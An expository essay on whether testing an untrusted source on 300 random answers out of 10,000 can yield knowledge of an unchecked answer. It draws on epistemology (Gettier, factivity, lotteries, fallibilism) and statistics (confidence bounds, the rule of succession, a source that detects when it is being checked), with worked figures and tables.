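# Can testing an untrusted source give knowledge of an unchecked claim?

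## The question and a worked example

A central question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, is what separates knowing something from merely having a true belief about it. The question becomes pressing when people depend on a source whose answers they cannot all check. If they have no reason to trust the source in advance, the obvious remedy is to test it on claims they can check another way and, if it does well, to believe it on the rest.

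Suppose a source, which may be a person, an instrument or a computer program, answers 10,000 questions. A verifier wants to use the answers but starts with no reason to accept any of them, so for her the source is untrusted. She picks 300 answers at random and checks each one herself. All 300 are correct. She then believes one of the remaining 9,700, call it answer 301, without checking it. Answer 301 is true, but does she know that it is?

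She has tested the source carefully, so it would be odd to treat her like someone who believed it on a whim. But she never checked answer 301. The source may have made a lucky guess, meaning that it answered correctly without any ability or evidence that made a correct answer likely. She can't tell a lucky guess from a competent answer. Her 300 checks are even compatible with errors in all 9,700 other answers, though anything close to that is extremely improbable given that she sampled at random.

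### What the question asks

The question is about propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from acquaintance with the example of Susan, whose knowing Alyssa is a relation to a person, while her knowing that Alyssa is a musician is a relation to a proposition. Knowing the answer to a question is also propositional. Someone who knows who won the election knows, of some candidate, that this candidate won. So if p is the proposition that the source gave as answer 301, the question is whether the verifier knows that p.

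Much of the modern discussion starts from a three-part definition, which the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), set out in order to refute. According to it, a subject S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Philosophers usually call this the traditional analysis of knowledge, though the tradition is short. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language textbooks of epistemology from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. He traces the search for definitions of this kind to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Many earlier writers thought that knowing was not a kind of believing. As late as 1949, the philosopher A. D. Woozley described it as the traditional view that knowledge is "reserved for certainties and therefore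 cannot be false", whereas a person can be sure of a belief and still be wrong. Woozley himself did not share this view. On that older view, the verifier believes answer 301, perhaps sensibly, but does not know it.

### Truth

The truth condition is the least disputed of the three. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, however confident they are. Philosophers express the general principle by calling knowledge factive:

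If S knows p, then p.

In symbols this is Kp → p. Haziza, in *How Knowledge Entails Truth*, counts it among the most widely accepted theses in philosophy. The usual support for it is linguistic. "Jill knows that her door is locked, but her door isn't locked" sounds like a contradiction, and the simplest explanation is that it is one.

People sometimes say that someone "knew" something false. Allan Hazlett's best-known example is that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that the cause was a bacterial infection. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration, or as speaking from the point of view of the people described. Hazlett takes them literally, as evidence about the verb "know", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, he accepts that knowledge itself, the state that interests epistemologists,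 requires truth. A few recent writers go further and hold that knowledge requires only approximate truth.

Kyle (2024), in *Proof That Knowledge Entails Truth*, tries to prove that claim without appealing to how people use the word "know". Suppose that someone knows that p, although p is false. Then she knows whether p. But anyone who knows whether p, when p is false, knows that p is false. So she knows that p and also knows that not-p, which is impossible. Hence nobody knows a falsehood. Haziza agrees that the argument is sound but doubts that it avoids relying on how people use the word. The step from "she knows whether p" to "she knows that p is false" already assumes that knowing whether means having the true answer, and someone willing to say that everyone once knew that stress caused ulcers would be just as willing to say that everyone once knew whether it did.

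This dispute matters very little to the verifier's case, because answer 301 is true. Under factivity, if 40 of the 9,700 unchecked answers are wrong, she knows none of those 40, however many other answers she checks successfully. But factivity requires only that what is known be true, so it gives no reason to deny knowledge when an answer is true. A lucky guess meets this requirement as easily as an expert's considered reply. Some philosophers have moved from "what is known cannot be false" to "a knower cannot be in a position where she might be wrong", but that further inference is contested.

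The truth condition also does not require that anyone be able to show that the answer is true. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads. So if the verifier does not know answer 301, some other condition on knowledge must be unmet.

### Belief and justification

Belief here means outright belief, which is treating the question as settled and is more than being fairly confident. A cautious verifier who reasons from samples might think answer 301 is very probably right without believing outright that it is. On the three-part analysis, she would then lack knowledge simply because she lacked the belief. The verifier in the case does believe outright that answer 301 is right.

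Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires belief, and the best-known counterexample includes a test. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Albert, who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he does not know when Queen Elizabeth died, but he gives the right year, 1603, and then correctly answers many other questions that he also thought he could not answer. Radford concluded that Albert knows the answer without believing it. He argued that it was not a lucky guess because the other correct answers indicate that Albert once learned these facts and never forgot them. Critics reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he is too unsure to know.

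The verifier uses a record much as Radford does, with two differences. In Radford's argument, the run of correct answers supports a claim about where Albert's answer about Elizabeth came from, namely old learning, and not just a claim about how often he is right. Also, Radford's verdict is about whether Albert knows the date, while the 300 checks raise the separate question of whether a listener who believed Albert because of his other answers would know it too.

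The justification condition rules out the believer's own guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William tosses a coin and, for no reason, feels sure it will land tails. It does, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it would. The verifier is clearly better placed than William, because she has 300 successful checks to point to. What those checks give her depends on what justification is, and epistemologists disagree about that. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence, and that her evidence depends only on her own mental states. On their view the 300 checks themselves justify her belief, and would justify it equally if the source were a fraud with an astonishing run of luck. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce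 a high proportion of true beliefs. On their view the checks are evidence that the source is reliable, but her belief is justified by the reliability itself, which she could be wrong about.

Both sides can accept that a justified belief may be false, which is one of Gettier's two starting assumptions. Suppose the verifier's belief is justified. It is also true. If the three-part analysis of knowledge were correct, that would be enough for her to know answer 301.

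### The stopped clock

Almost all contemporary epistemologists think it is not correct. One of the plainest counterexamples comes from Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948), published fifteen years before Gettier's paper. In the version in Hetherington's *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018), someone walks past a clock on a wall, sees that it reads 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. It is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The belief is true, and the passer-by has decent evidence for it: the clock face and a long history of relying on clocks. Still, it seems wrong to say that he knows the time, because he happened to look at the one moment that morning when the stopped clock was right.

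Gettier's own examples have the same structure. The believer has good evidence, but the belief is true for reasons unrelated to that evidence. A natural diagnosis is that the believer relies on a false assumption, as the passer-by does in assuming that the clock is running.

Suppose the verifier reasons that the source can answer questions of this sort and used that ability on question 301. If the source in fact guessed, her belief rests on a falsehood, and her position is much like that of the man who looked at the stopped clock. But a second look ten minutes later would have exposed the clock, while the source has passed 300 checks. A source that guessed only on question 301 is more like a good clock that briefly malfunctioned but still showed the right time.

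She could also reason more cautiously, assuming nothing about how the source arrived at this particular answer and arguing only that nearly all of its answers are right, so this one is too. Her premise need not be false, but her belief would then rest on a proportion, and beliefs based on proportions raise a separate problem.

### The lottery ticket

A fair lottery has an enormous number of tickets and one winner. After the draw, a ticket holder who has not heard the result believes, purely because of the odds, that his ticket has lost. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, call the claim that a particular ticket has lost a lottery proposition. In one of their examples the chance of winning is one in 14 million, so the belief is 99.999993 per cent probable. Many philosophers deny that the ticket holder knows his ticket has lost, even when it has. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge,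 Assertion, and Lotteries*, observes that with one ticket in 20 million it seems fine to say "It's probably a loser", but the holder does not seem to know that it is one. *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief*, a 2020 article in *Synthese*, reports wide agreement that the holder does not know, but argues that he does.

The ticket holder has made no false assumption, and his belief is far more likely to be true than 300 checks alone could make the verifier's. If he lacks knowledge, a true belief can be about as probable as anyone likes and still not be knowledge. It is much less clear that the verifier is in the same position, because a good run of answers may be a sign that the source has a real ability to answer correctly, whereas a ticket loses by chance.

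Her checks also don't examine the subject matter of answer 301, though some tests do better. A track-record test, like her 300 checks, compares the source's answers to other questions with answers the verifier can establish independently. A challenge test asks the source random questions that it can answer reliably only if the claim at issue is true.

### Four answers

The strictest answer comes from infallibilism, the view that a person knows p only if her evidence rules out every possibility that p is false. On this view, the verifier does not know the unchecked claim, because her evidence leaves open the possibility that it is false. The obvious objection is that hardly anyone's evidence about anything meets this standard. Most epistemologists are fallibilists, who hold that a person can know p on evidence that does not guarantee p.

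A fallibilist can say yes, provided that the source is reliable and the answer is right. The simplest form of reliabilism defines knowledge as true belief produced by a reliable process, instead of as justified true belief. If the source gets nearly all of the 10,000 questions right, believing it is a reliable process, so the verifier knows answer 301 if it is right. If she had happened to pick a question the source got wrong, she could have believed the answer on the same grounds without knowing it.

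Other fallibilists hold that statistical support alone cannot give her knowledge. They also require something missing from the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Some require safety, which means that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Others require normic support, which means that if the belief were false despite the evidence, that would be abnormal and would call for an explanation. A winning ticket calls for no explanation, because some ticket had to win. An error by a source with a perfect record over 300 checks might call for one, depending on what produced the record.

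The remaining answer is that it depends, either on the standard for knowledge or on what she is supposed to know. Contextualists compare "know" with "tall". A boy may be tall for his class but not for a basketball team. Similarly, it may be right to say in ordinary conversation that the verifier knows that answer 301 is correct, but wrong once somebody has raised the possibility of a guess. One can instead keep the standard fixed and change the proposition. Ebert and colleagues separate the claim that a ticket has lost from the claim that it has very likely lost. Many philosophers who deny that the odds can justify believing the first accept that they justify believing the second. One could likewise say that the verifier knows that answer 301 is very likely correct, but not that it is correct.

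## What a run of correct answers shows

If the verifier checks a random sample of 300 of the source's 10,000 answers and finds them all correct, she can almost rule out a bad source, but she has little evidence to distinguish a very good source from a perfect one. If half of the 10,000 answers were wrong, a sample with no errors would be even less likely than 300 heads in a row from a fair coin. If only one were wrong, she would probably still find no errors.

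### A limit on the error rate

Suppose that a fraction e of the source's answers are wrong. A randomly chosen answer is then correct with probability 1 − e, and 300 of them are all correct with probability (1 − e)^300. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run. By convention, statisticians look for the error rate at which a clean run would have had a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − e)^300 = 0.05

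e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.99 per cent. If the error rate were any higher, a run with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty.

The rule of three gives nearly the same figure. After n checks without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small, so 300e ≈ 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. An operation with no deaths among 300 patients could still have a death rate of 1 per cent.

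The verifier never draws the same answer twice, but the formula treats her checks as independent, as if she could. Counting exactly for a batch of 10,000 changes the bound to 97 wrong answers. The table gives several sources' chances of passing every check.

| Wrong answers among the 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 33 | 37% |
| 97 | 5.1% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

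A source that is wrong once in 1,000 answers therefore passes about 74 per cent of the time. If somebody has planted a single lie among the 10,000 answers, the verifier has a 3 per cent chance of finding it with her 300 checks. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to check 9,500 answers, which would leave her little need for the source. The bound also limits only wrong answers, and a source can guess more often than it is wrong, because some guesses are right.

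### Why 95 per cent confidence is not a 95 per cent probability

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the verifier's procedure. If she tests many sources and computes a bound for each, at least 95 per cent of her bounds will be correct in the long run, whatever the sources are like. That figure covers all her bounds, including the higher ones she computes for sources that fail some checks, so it doesn't follow that 95 per cent of the sources with clean records have error rates below 0.99 per cent. Nor does it follow that this source's error rate is below 0.99 per cent with a probability of 95 per cent. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this kind of inference the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy.

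Suppose a verifier checks 300 answers from each of 1,000 sources. One source is perfect, and each of the other 999 has 200 wrong answers among its 10,000. The perfect source will pass every check, and about two of the others will pass by luck. Only the perfect one has an error rate below 0.99 per cent, so a verifier who looked only at the clean records and applied that bound to each would be wrong about most of them. The procedure is still sound, because nearly all the bad sources show some errors and get higher bounds.

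The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection in 1934, when Jerzy Neyman was introducing confidence intervals. He wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", since people want to know the chance that the true value lies within the limits, and that requires some judgment of how likely the various values were beforehand. Morey and colleagues point out that Neyman himself said outright that the 95 per cent is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. He was offering a policy for limiting how often one makes false statements.

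The judgment that Bowley asked for is a prior probability distribution, or prior, which is the probability assigned to each error rate before the checks. The simplest is the uniform prior, in which every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Given that prior and 300 clean checks, there is a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/301), which is again about 0.99 per cent. The verifier can now state a probability for the error rate, but only because she has added an assumption that did not come from the checks.

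Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that no prior is neutral in cases like this one. Statisticians use several priors that they call noninformative, and these give very different answers when the data contain no errors. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the verifier's 95 per cent limit would be about 0.64 per cent instead of 0.99, and with others it can be as close to zero as one likes. Before any testing, these priors also give even odds that the source is wrong more than half the time, which few people would believe about a source they had bothered to test. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects what one knows.

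### The probability of the next answer

The verifier wants to believe one answer, so she needs the probability that this answer is correct, and the limit on the error rate is not that. To get it, she averages the probability of a correct answer over all possible error rates, giving each the weight it has after the checks. With a uniform prior, the average is

∫(1 − e)^301 de ÷ ∫(1 − e)^300 de = (1/302) ÷ (1/301) = 301/302,

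where both integrals run from 0 to 1. That is about 99.67 per cent. This is an instance of the rule of succession, according to which an event that has happened n times in a row will happen the next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Later writers ridiculed him for this, usually leaving out his next sentence, where he said the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. The rule takes into account only the record of past results. If the verifier also knew how the source arrived at its answers, the probability she should assign could be higher or lower than 301/302.

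Laplace's derivation allows for endless repetitions, whereas the verifier has a batch of 10,000, but the probability is the same in both cases. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts that the philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the finite case in 1918, as several others had before him, and found that the probability depends only on the number of checks, so it would also be 301/302 for a batch of ten million.

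The size of the batch does matter to the claim that the source made no mistakes at all. With a uniform prior over the possible numbers of wrong answers, the probability that all 10,000 answers are correct, given 300 checks that found no errors, is 301/10,001, or about 3 per cent. Broad's contemporaries saw results like this as a serious setback for justifying induction by probability. But Zabell explains that the low figure comes from the prior, which gave a perfect batch a probability of only 1 in 10,001. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed setting aside some prior probability for the hypothesis that there are no exceptions. If the verifier sets aside 10 per cent for a perfect batch and spreads the rest evenly over the other possibilities, the same 300 checks raise the probability of a perfect batch to about 97 per cent.

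The probability of a perfect batch is 3 per cent under one reasonable-looking prior and 97 per cent under the other, but the probability that the next answer is correct differs little, at 99.67 per cent and 99.99 per cent. Even in the pool of 1,000 mostly mediocre sources, where a source with a clean record is mediocre two times out of three, its next answer is about 98.6 per cent likely to be correct. The verifier can therefore be badly mistaken about how good the source is and still be nearly right about how likely answer 301 is to be correct.

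However, if she began certain that the source was answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, she would have to put its run of 300 correct answers down to luck and give the next answer a probability of one half of being correct. She would be very stubborn to hold that prior, but it is mathematically permissible.

It also matters that she uses the average error rate here and not the upper bound. The upper bound is a cautious estimate of the test's reliability, but it can understate the chance that a positive result is correct. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example in which the wrong choice could do harm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected roughly one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8 per cent probability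 that the baby had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior after consulting medical experts, and the resulting average rate gives a probability of 5.3 per cent, almost three times as high.

### From a rate to a single answer

All these calculations treat answer 301 as just another answer from the source. The verifier reasons from "nearly all of its answers are correct" to "this one very probably is too", which philosophers call a statistical syllogism. But answer 301 also belongs to many other classes. The question may be about chemistry, or unusually long, and the source may do much worse on such questions than overall. Philosophers call the problem of deciding which class should determine the probability the reference class problem.

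The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, illustrates this with a 21-year-old man called Cheesewright. If 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, one should be 17 per cent confident that he will. But if he has tuberculosis, and 97 per cent of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis develop a cough, one should be 97 per cent confident.

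Williamson argues that this conflicts with the standard theory of probability, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose one knows both statistics and learns that Cheesewright does not have tuberculosis. The narrowest class with a known rate is still that of 21-year-olds, so the figure should be 17 per cent. It should also be 17 per cent before one learns whether he has the disease. But that earlier figure must be a weighted average of the figure if he has tuberculosis, 97 per cent, and the figure if he does not, 17 per cent. The average is 17 only if there was no chance that he had the disease. One could slightly lower the figure for people without tuberculosis, but the size of the reduction depends on how common the disease is at that age, which neither statistic gives. Williamson responds by defending a non-standard form of Bayesianism, the approach that treats probabilities as rational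 degrees of belief.

Treating the probability as a degree of belief does not by itself remove the difficulty. Devanesan (2023) makes this point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, against a proposal to interpret the probabilities doctors give individual patients as degrees of belief. The doctor still has to decide which objective considerations matter, and so does the verifier.

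She can avoid much of the problem if she has no reason to treat answer 301 differently from the answers she checked. A series of answers is called exchangeable for her if rearranging any pattern of right and wrong answers doesn't change its probability. For example, if exactly one of the 301 answers is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of them. Zabell credits the logician W. E. Johnson with introducing the idea in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with showing how much of inductive reasoning one can build on it.

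Random selection makes the answers exchangeable. Suppose the verifier shuffles all 10,000 answers, checks the first 300 and believes the next one. She gets a clean run and a false belief only if exactly one of the first 301 answers is wrong and it comes last. Because she shuffled, the probability of this is at most 1/301, or about 0.33 per cent. This bound requires no prior over error rates and holds whatever the source is like and whatever it intended.

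But this is a probability from before the checks, so it has the same limitation as the confidence bound. She has to divide it by the probability of a clean run to find the probability that answer 301 is wrong given that the run was clean. If she gave a clean run at least a one in ten chance beforehand, the result is at most 10/301, or about 3.3 per cent. If she thought a clean run almost impossible, she learns very little from the argument.

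Even when answers are exchangeable, a run of correct ones can make the rest slightly more suspect. Suppose the verifier knows that exactly one of the 10,000 answers is a lie. Each correct answer she checks leaves fewer that could be the lie. After 300 correct answers, the probability that any given unchecked answer is the lie has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,700. That is still tiny, but under Laplace's rule it would have fallen.

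Without a shuffle, exchangeability is a substantial assumption. Williamson, citing Donald Gillies, says that it is usually appropriate only for outcomes one believes to be objectively independent. Laplace observed that if one changes the coin at every throw, past throws give no information about the next. Likewise, past answers give no information about the next if the "source" is an office where a different person, hired without regard to skill, picks up the telephone each time.

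A question that the verifier asks tomorrow was never in the shuffle either, so to rely on the answer she has to assume that the source will go on as before. That assumption is a case of what Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. David Hume argued that no reasoning can establish that principle without circularity. For answer 301, which was already in the batch when she made her draw, the verifier has to assume that the draw was fair, but not that the future will be like the past.

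### When the checkable questions are the easy ones

People often test a source on the questions they can settle themselves and then use it for those they can't. Suppose the verifier can check only the 8,000 of the 10,000 questions that have answers in reference books, and she draws her 300 from these. The source is wrong on one in 1,000 of the 8,000 and on 40 per cent of the other 2,000, which are harder.

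Her chance of a clean run is still about 74 per cent. But the batch contains 808 wrong answers, 8 among the checkable questions and 800 among the rest, so the limit of 97 is far too low. If she now believes an answer she can't check, it has only a 60 per cent chance of being correct. If she could have sampled from the whole batch, her chance of a clean run would have been less than one in a billion.

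More checks of the same kind would not help, because she could check all 8,000 easy questions, find the 8 errors and still have no measurement of the source's performance on the other 2,000. Reichenbach's rule would also mislead her here if she applied it mechanically. She has no statistics for the uncheckable questions, so she would have to use the error rate for a wider class that includes the easy ones. Williamson allows for this by restricting the rule to cases where one has no more pertinent information, and the fact that a question is too hard to look up is surely pertinent. If an expert could settle 30 of the hard questions at some expense, and the source had answered them all correctly, that would limit the error rate among the hard questions to about 9.5 per cent. This limit is much weaker than 0.99 per cent, but it would apply to the kind of question she cannot check herself.

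A milder version of the problem arises even when the verifier can check everything. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 questions are very hard, and the source gets half of these wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 300 will include only one or two of the hard questions on average, and the source will pass about 47 per cent of the time. An answer that the verifier picks at random is still almost certain to be correct. But people tend to consult a source about questions they find hard. If she picks answer 301 because the question is one of the hard ones, the probability that it is correct is one half. Random checking measures average accuracy over the batch, so a source can pass even if it is unreliable on a small group of questions.

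### A source that can tell when it is being checked

Some sources answer checked questions differently from unchecked ones. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognise an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The cars would have passed that test however many times it was repeated.

The more often the source recognises checks, the weaker this evidence becomes. Suppose the source recognises a check with probability d and always answers correctly when it does. Suppose also that it never mistakes an ordinary question for a check, and that it answers ordinary questions and unrecognised checks wrongly at rate e. A checked answer is then wrong with probability (1 − d)e, and the 0.99 per cent limit from the 300 checks applies only to this product. If the source recognises nine checks in ten, its error rate on ordinary questions could be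 as high as 9.9 per cent. If it recognises 99 in 100, the error rate could be 99 per cent, and the checks show practically nothing.

The verifier's best protection is to choose which answers to check only after the source has given them all. In the original case, the source can't take special care over the 300 checked answers, because she picks them at random after it has given all 10,000. A hostile source can still decide how many lies to tell, and it may work out that a single lie has a 97 per cent chance of escaping notice, but it can't make its lies fall outside a random sample. The protection disappears if the verifier asks 300 test questions before her real ones, if the source can predict which answers she will check (say, because she always checks every thirtieth), or if it can change its answers after the draw.

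If the verifier chooses at random which answers to check, the ones she checks are a fair sample of the batch. This holds even if the source is malicious, provided that its answers are already fixed and it can't foresee the draw. Random selection doesn't extend the result to questions outside the batch or make her checks accurate. If she checks the answers against the same encyclopedia that the source copied from, she will count the encyclopedia's mistakes as correct answers.

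It also does not protect her if she picks answer 301 in a way that favours errors. A source that wants to deceive her about one thing needs to lie only once, and it may influence which answer she relies on. A dishonest adviser could give 9,999 pieces of sound advice and then draw attention to the investment in which he has a stake. The probability that his advice about that investment is false may be close to 1, even though only one answer in 10,000 is false.

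Suppose, then, that the source fixed its answers before the draw, the verifier drew both her 300 checks and answer 301 at random, and she checked accurately. If she also began with Laplace's uniform prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely, the probability that answer 301 is correct is 301/302. Infallibilists and reliabilists can both accept this figure. They disagree about whether the verifier knows the answer if she believes it on this basis and it is true.

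## Whether the truth requirement demands certainty

It is tempting to settle the verifier's case with nothing but the truth requirement:

1. If the verifier knows that answer 301 is correct, then it is correct.
2. Answer 301 might be wrong.
3. So the verifier does not know that answer 301 is correct.

The conclusion does not follow, though both premises sound right. The first follows from factivity. The second is supported by Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 1 in 302 that the next answer is wrong even after 300 clean checks. But factivity alone would show that she lacks knowledge only if answer 301 *were* wrong, and in this case it is right. If the argument worked, a similar one would show that answer 301 is not true: if it is true, then it is true; it might be false; so it is not true.

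### Where the argument goes wrong

The mistake is a scope error, which means that it depends on how much of a sentence the word "necessarily" governs. Factivity holds in every possible situation. With □ for "necessarily", that is

□(Kp → p).

In other words, there is no possible situation in which someone knows that p and p is false. The tempting argument relies on a different claim:

Kp → □p.

Knowledge is factive, which means that people can know only what is true. It doesn't follow that they can know only what could not have been false. Necessarily, every bachelor is unmarried, but a bachelor could still have married. Similarly, a woman who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining, although the day could have been dry. Factivity requires only that, had it been dry, she would not have known that it was raining.

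If answer 301 could have been wrong, it follows only that the verifier could have failed to know it. She can still know it as things are. Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, quotes the epistemologist Baron Reed making the same distinction. Reed says that a person can know something that "could have been false", which is different from knowing something that is false.

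Factivity requires that what the verifier knows be true, but it doesn't require her evidence to guarantee that it is. People therefore make a similar mistake when they reason that, since the 300 checks don't guarantee that answer 301 is correct, she doesn't know that it is. Because her evidence is compatible with answer 301 being wrong, it is also compatible with her not knowing that it is correct, so she can't prove from her records that she knows. But people often know things without being able to prove that they know them, as a small child can know where her shoes are.

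The argument is valid on one reading of "might". If "answer 301 might be wrong" means that it is wrong for all the verifier knows, then she doesn't know that it is correct. But on that reading, nobody can accept the second premise without first deciding that she lacks knowledge, which is what the argument had to establish. The 1 in 302 probability of error doesn't support that premise unless one already assumes that knowledge requires a probability of 1.

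### Sorting a thousand answers

Suppose that a source gives 1,000 answers and knows 996 of them. On each of the other four questions, it guesses at random among four options. Suppose that one guess is right and three are wrong, which is the average result and happens 42 per cent of the time. The verifier checks 300 answers at random, finds no errors (she has about a one in three chance of this) and then believes one of the remaining 700.

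| Answers | How the source arrived at them | True? | Could the verifier know one unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 996 | Knowledge | Yes | Disputed |
| 1 | Guess | Yes | No, because the source was lucky |
| 3 | Guess | No | No, because they are false |

The truth requirement excludes the three answers in a thousand that are false. Excluding lucky guesses takes a further condition, because they are true. Since Gettier, most epistemologists have accepted some condition against luck, but they disagree about how to state it, and safety is only one candidate.

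Hetherington suspects that this condition is a hidden form of infallibilism. Norton reports that he thinks people who deny knowledge in Gettier's cases are demanding infallibility without noticing it. If he is right, the reason for excluding the one lucky guess would exclude the other 996 answers too. But a weaker requirement excludes only the guess. The source gave the 996 answers because it knew them, whereas nothing it knew led it to the right option when it guessed. One can require that kind of connection between the answer and the truth without requiring the verifier's evidence to guarantee that the answer is true.

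That leaves the 996. They are true and the source did not guess them, and whether its four guesses elsewhere count against them is a separate question. An infallibilist has a better argument about them than the tempting one:

1. A person knows that p only if her evidence rules out every possibility that p is false.
2. The verifier has the same evidence for each of the 700 unchecked answers, and three of those are false.
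3. So her evidence does not rule out error for any of the 700, and she knows none of them.

This argument is valid and contains no scope error. If it is also sound, the case may be misdescribed, because the source knows 996 answers only if its own evidence for each is just as conclusive. But the first premise is infallibilism, which does not follow from factivity and needs separate support.

### "I know it, but it might be wrong"

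The best-known support for requiring certainty comes from ordinary speech. "I know that answer 301 is correct, but it might be wrong" sounds like a contradiction. Patrick Rysiew gave the name "concessive knowledge attributions" to sentences like this, in which the speaker claims knowledge and then concedes a possible error. The philosopher David Lewis thought that fallibilists were committed to saying such things, and that to speak of knowledge despite uneliminated possibilities of error "just sounds contradictory". He accepted infallibilism, which requires eliminating every possibility of error, but as part of his contextualism, he exempted possibilities that people may properly ignore.

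Stoutenburg argues from this observation in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*. In one of his examples, a driver claims to know that his car is still outside the library but adds that a thief may have taken it by now. The driver sounds as if he is contradicting himself, and the simplest explanation is that he is. If so, then by our own standards, knowing something requires being able to eliminate the possibility that it is false.

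In *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, Trent Dougherty and Rysiew think that the two halves of a sentence like "I know it, but I might be wrong" are consistent, and that the problem is saying them together. They define possibility by evidence: something is possible for a person if her evidence does not entail that it is false, or, more finely, if it has a non-negligible probability on her evidence. By that definition, people often know things that are possibly false. But people don't mention a possibility of error without some particular reason to take it seriously. So a speaker who claims to know something and then mentions that she might be wrong conveys confidence and then real doubt.

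Stoutenburg objects that speakers can normally cancel a suggestion of this kind. "I don't like Zeke" usually conveys dislike, but the speaker can cancel that suggestion by explaining that she has no feelings about Zeke either way. If the verifier says, "I know that answer 301 is correct, but it might be wrong, and I really do know that it is correct," she only makes things worse. Dougherty and Rysiew had already argued, in answer to an earlier critic, that the right context cancels the suggestion. Someone can say that he knows his team is going to lose but will keep watching just in case, without seeming to contradict himself. The example sounds natural, but it is weak evidence, since people exaggerate about sport and also say that they are "sure" of a result while they keep watching.

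Jessica Brown, another fallibilist, lets people claim knowledge while conceding that they might be wrong, but only when the possibility of error is remote. In her example, Alice claims to know that Charlie will arrive at the theatre on time while granting that aliens may have abducted him. Stoutenburg doubts that Alice considers alien abduction a genuine possibility. Either way, the example gives the verifier little support, because sources often make errors and she can estimate the chance of one in answer 301, which makes it a less remote possibility than alien abduction.

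Stanley (2005), in *Fallibilism And Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, gives fallibilists a better reply. He agrees with Lewis that these sentences are usually false, but denies that they express fallibilism. On the common view of "might", "answer 301 might be wrong" means roughly that it is wrong for all the speaker knows. Given this meaning and the factivity of knowledge, the verifier would contradict herself by adding it to "I know that answer 301 is correct", however good or bad her evidence was. Fallibilists claim that she can know something on evidence that does not entail it. A sentence expressing that claim, such as "I know that answer 301 is correct, although my checks don't strictly guarantee it", is much easier to accept.

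Stanley's reply depends on that view of "might", which Worsnip rejects in *Possibly False Knowledge* (2015). Someone asked for the capital of South Africa can sensibly say that she thinks she knows the answer, Pretoria, but that it might be Johannesburg. If "it might be Johannesburg" implied that she did not know it was Pretoria, her reply would amount to "I think I know, but I don't", which sounds terrible. Worsnip suggests that "I know it, but it might be false" clashes because claiming to know something sets aside the possibilities in which it is false, which makes the second half of the sentence false. Someone who has the knowledge but hasn't just claimed it can truly say that she might be wrong. Worsnip keeps factivity, the principle that nobody knows a falsehood, but holds that people know things that are, for them, possibly false.

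Even if the concessive sentences are contradictory, the sceptical conclusion may not follow. Marushak, in *Nonclassical Logic and Skepticism*, compares them with "It's raining, but it might not be raining". That also sounds contradictory, yet nobody would infer from "it might not be raining" that it isn't raining. Marushak explains this with a logic developed by Seth Yalcin, in which a person's information is the set of possibilities it leaves open. The set supports "it is raining" if it rains in all of those possibilities, and "it might not be raining" if it doesn't rain in at least one. No coherent set supports both sentences. But a set with both rainy and dry possibilities supports "it might not be raining" without supporting "it is not raining".

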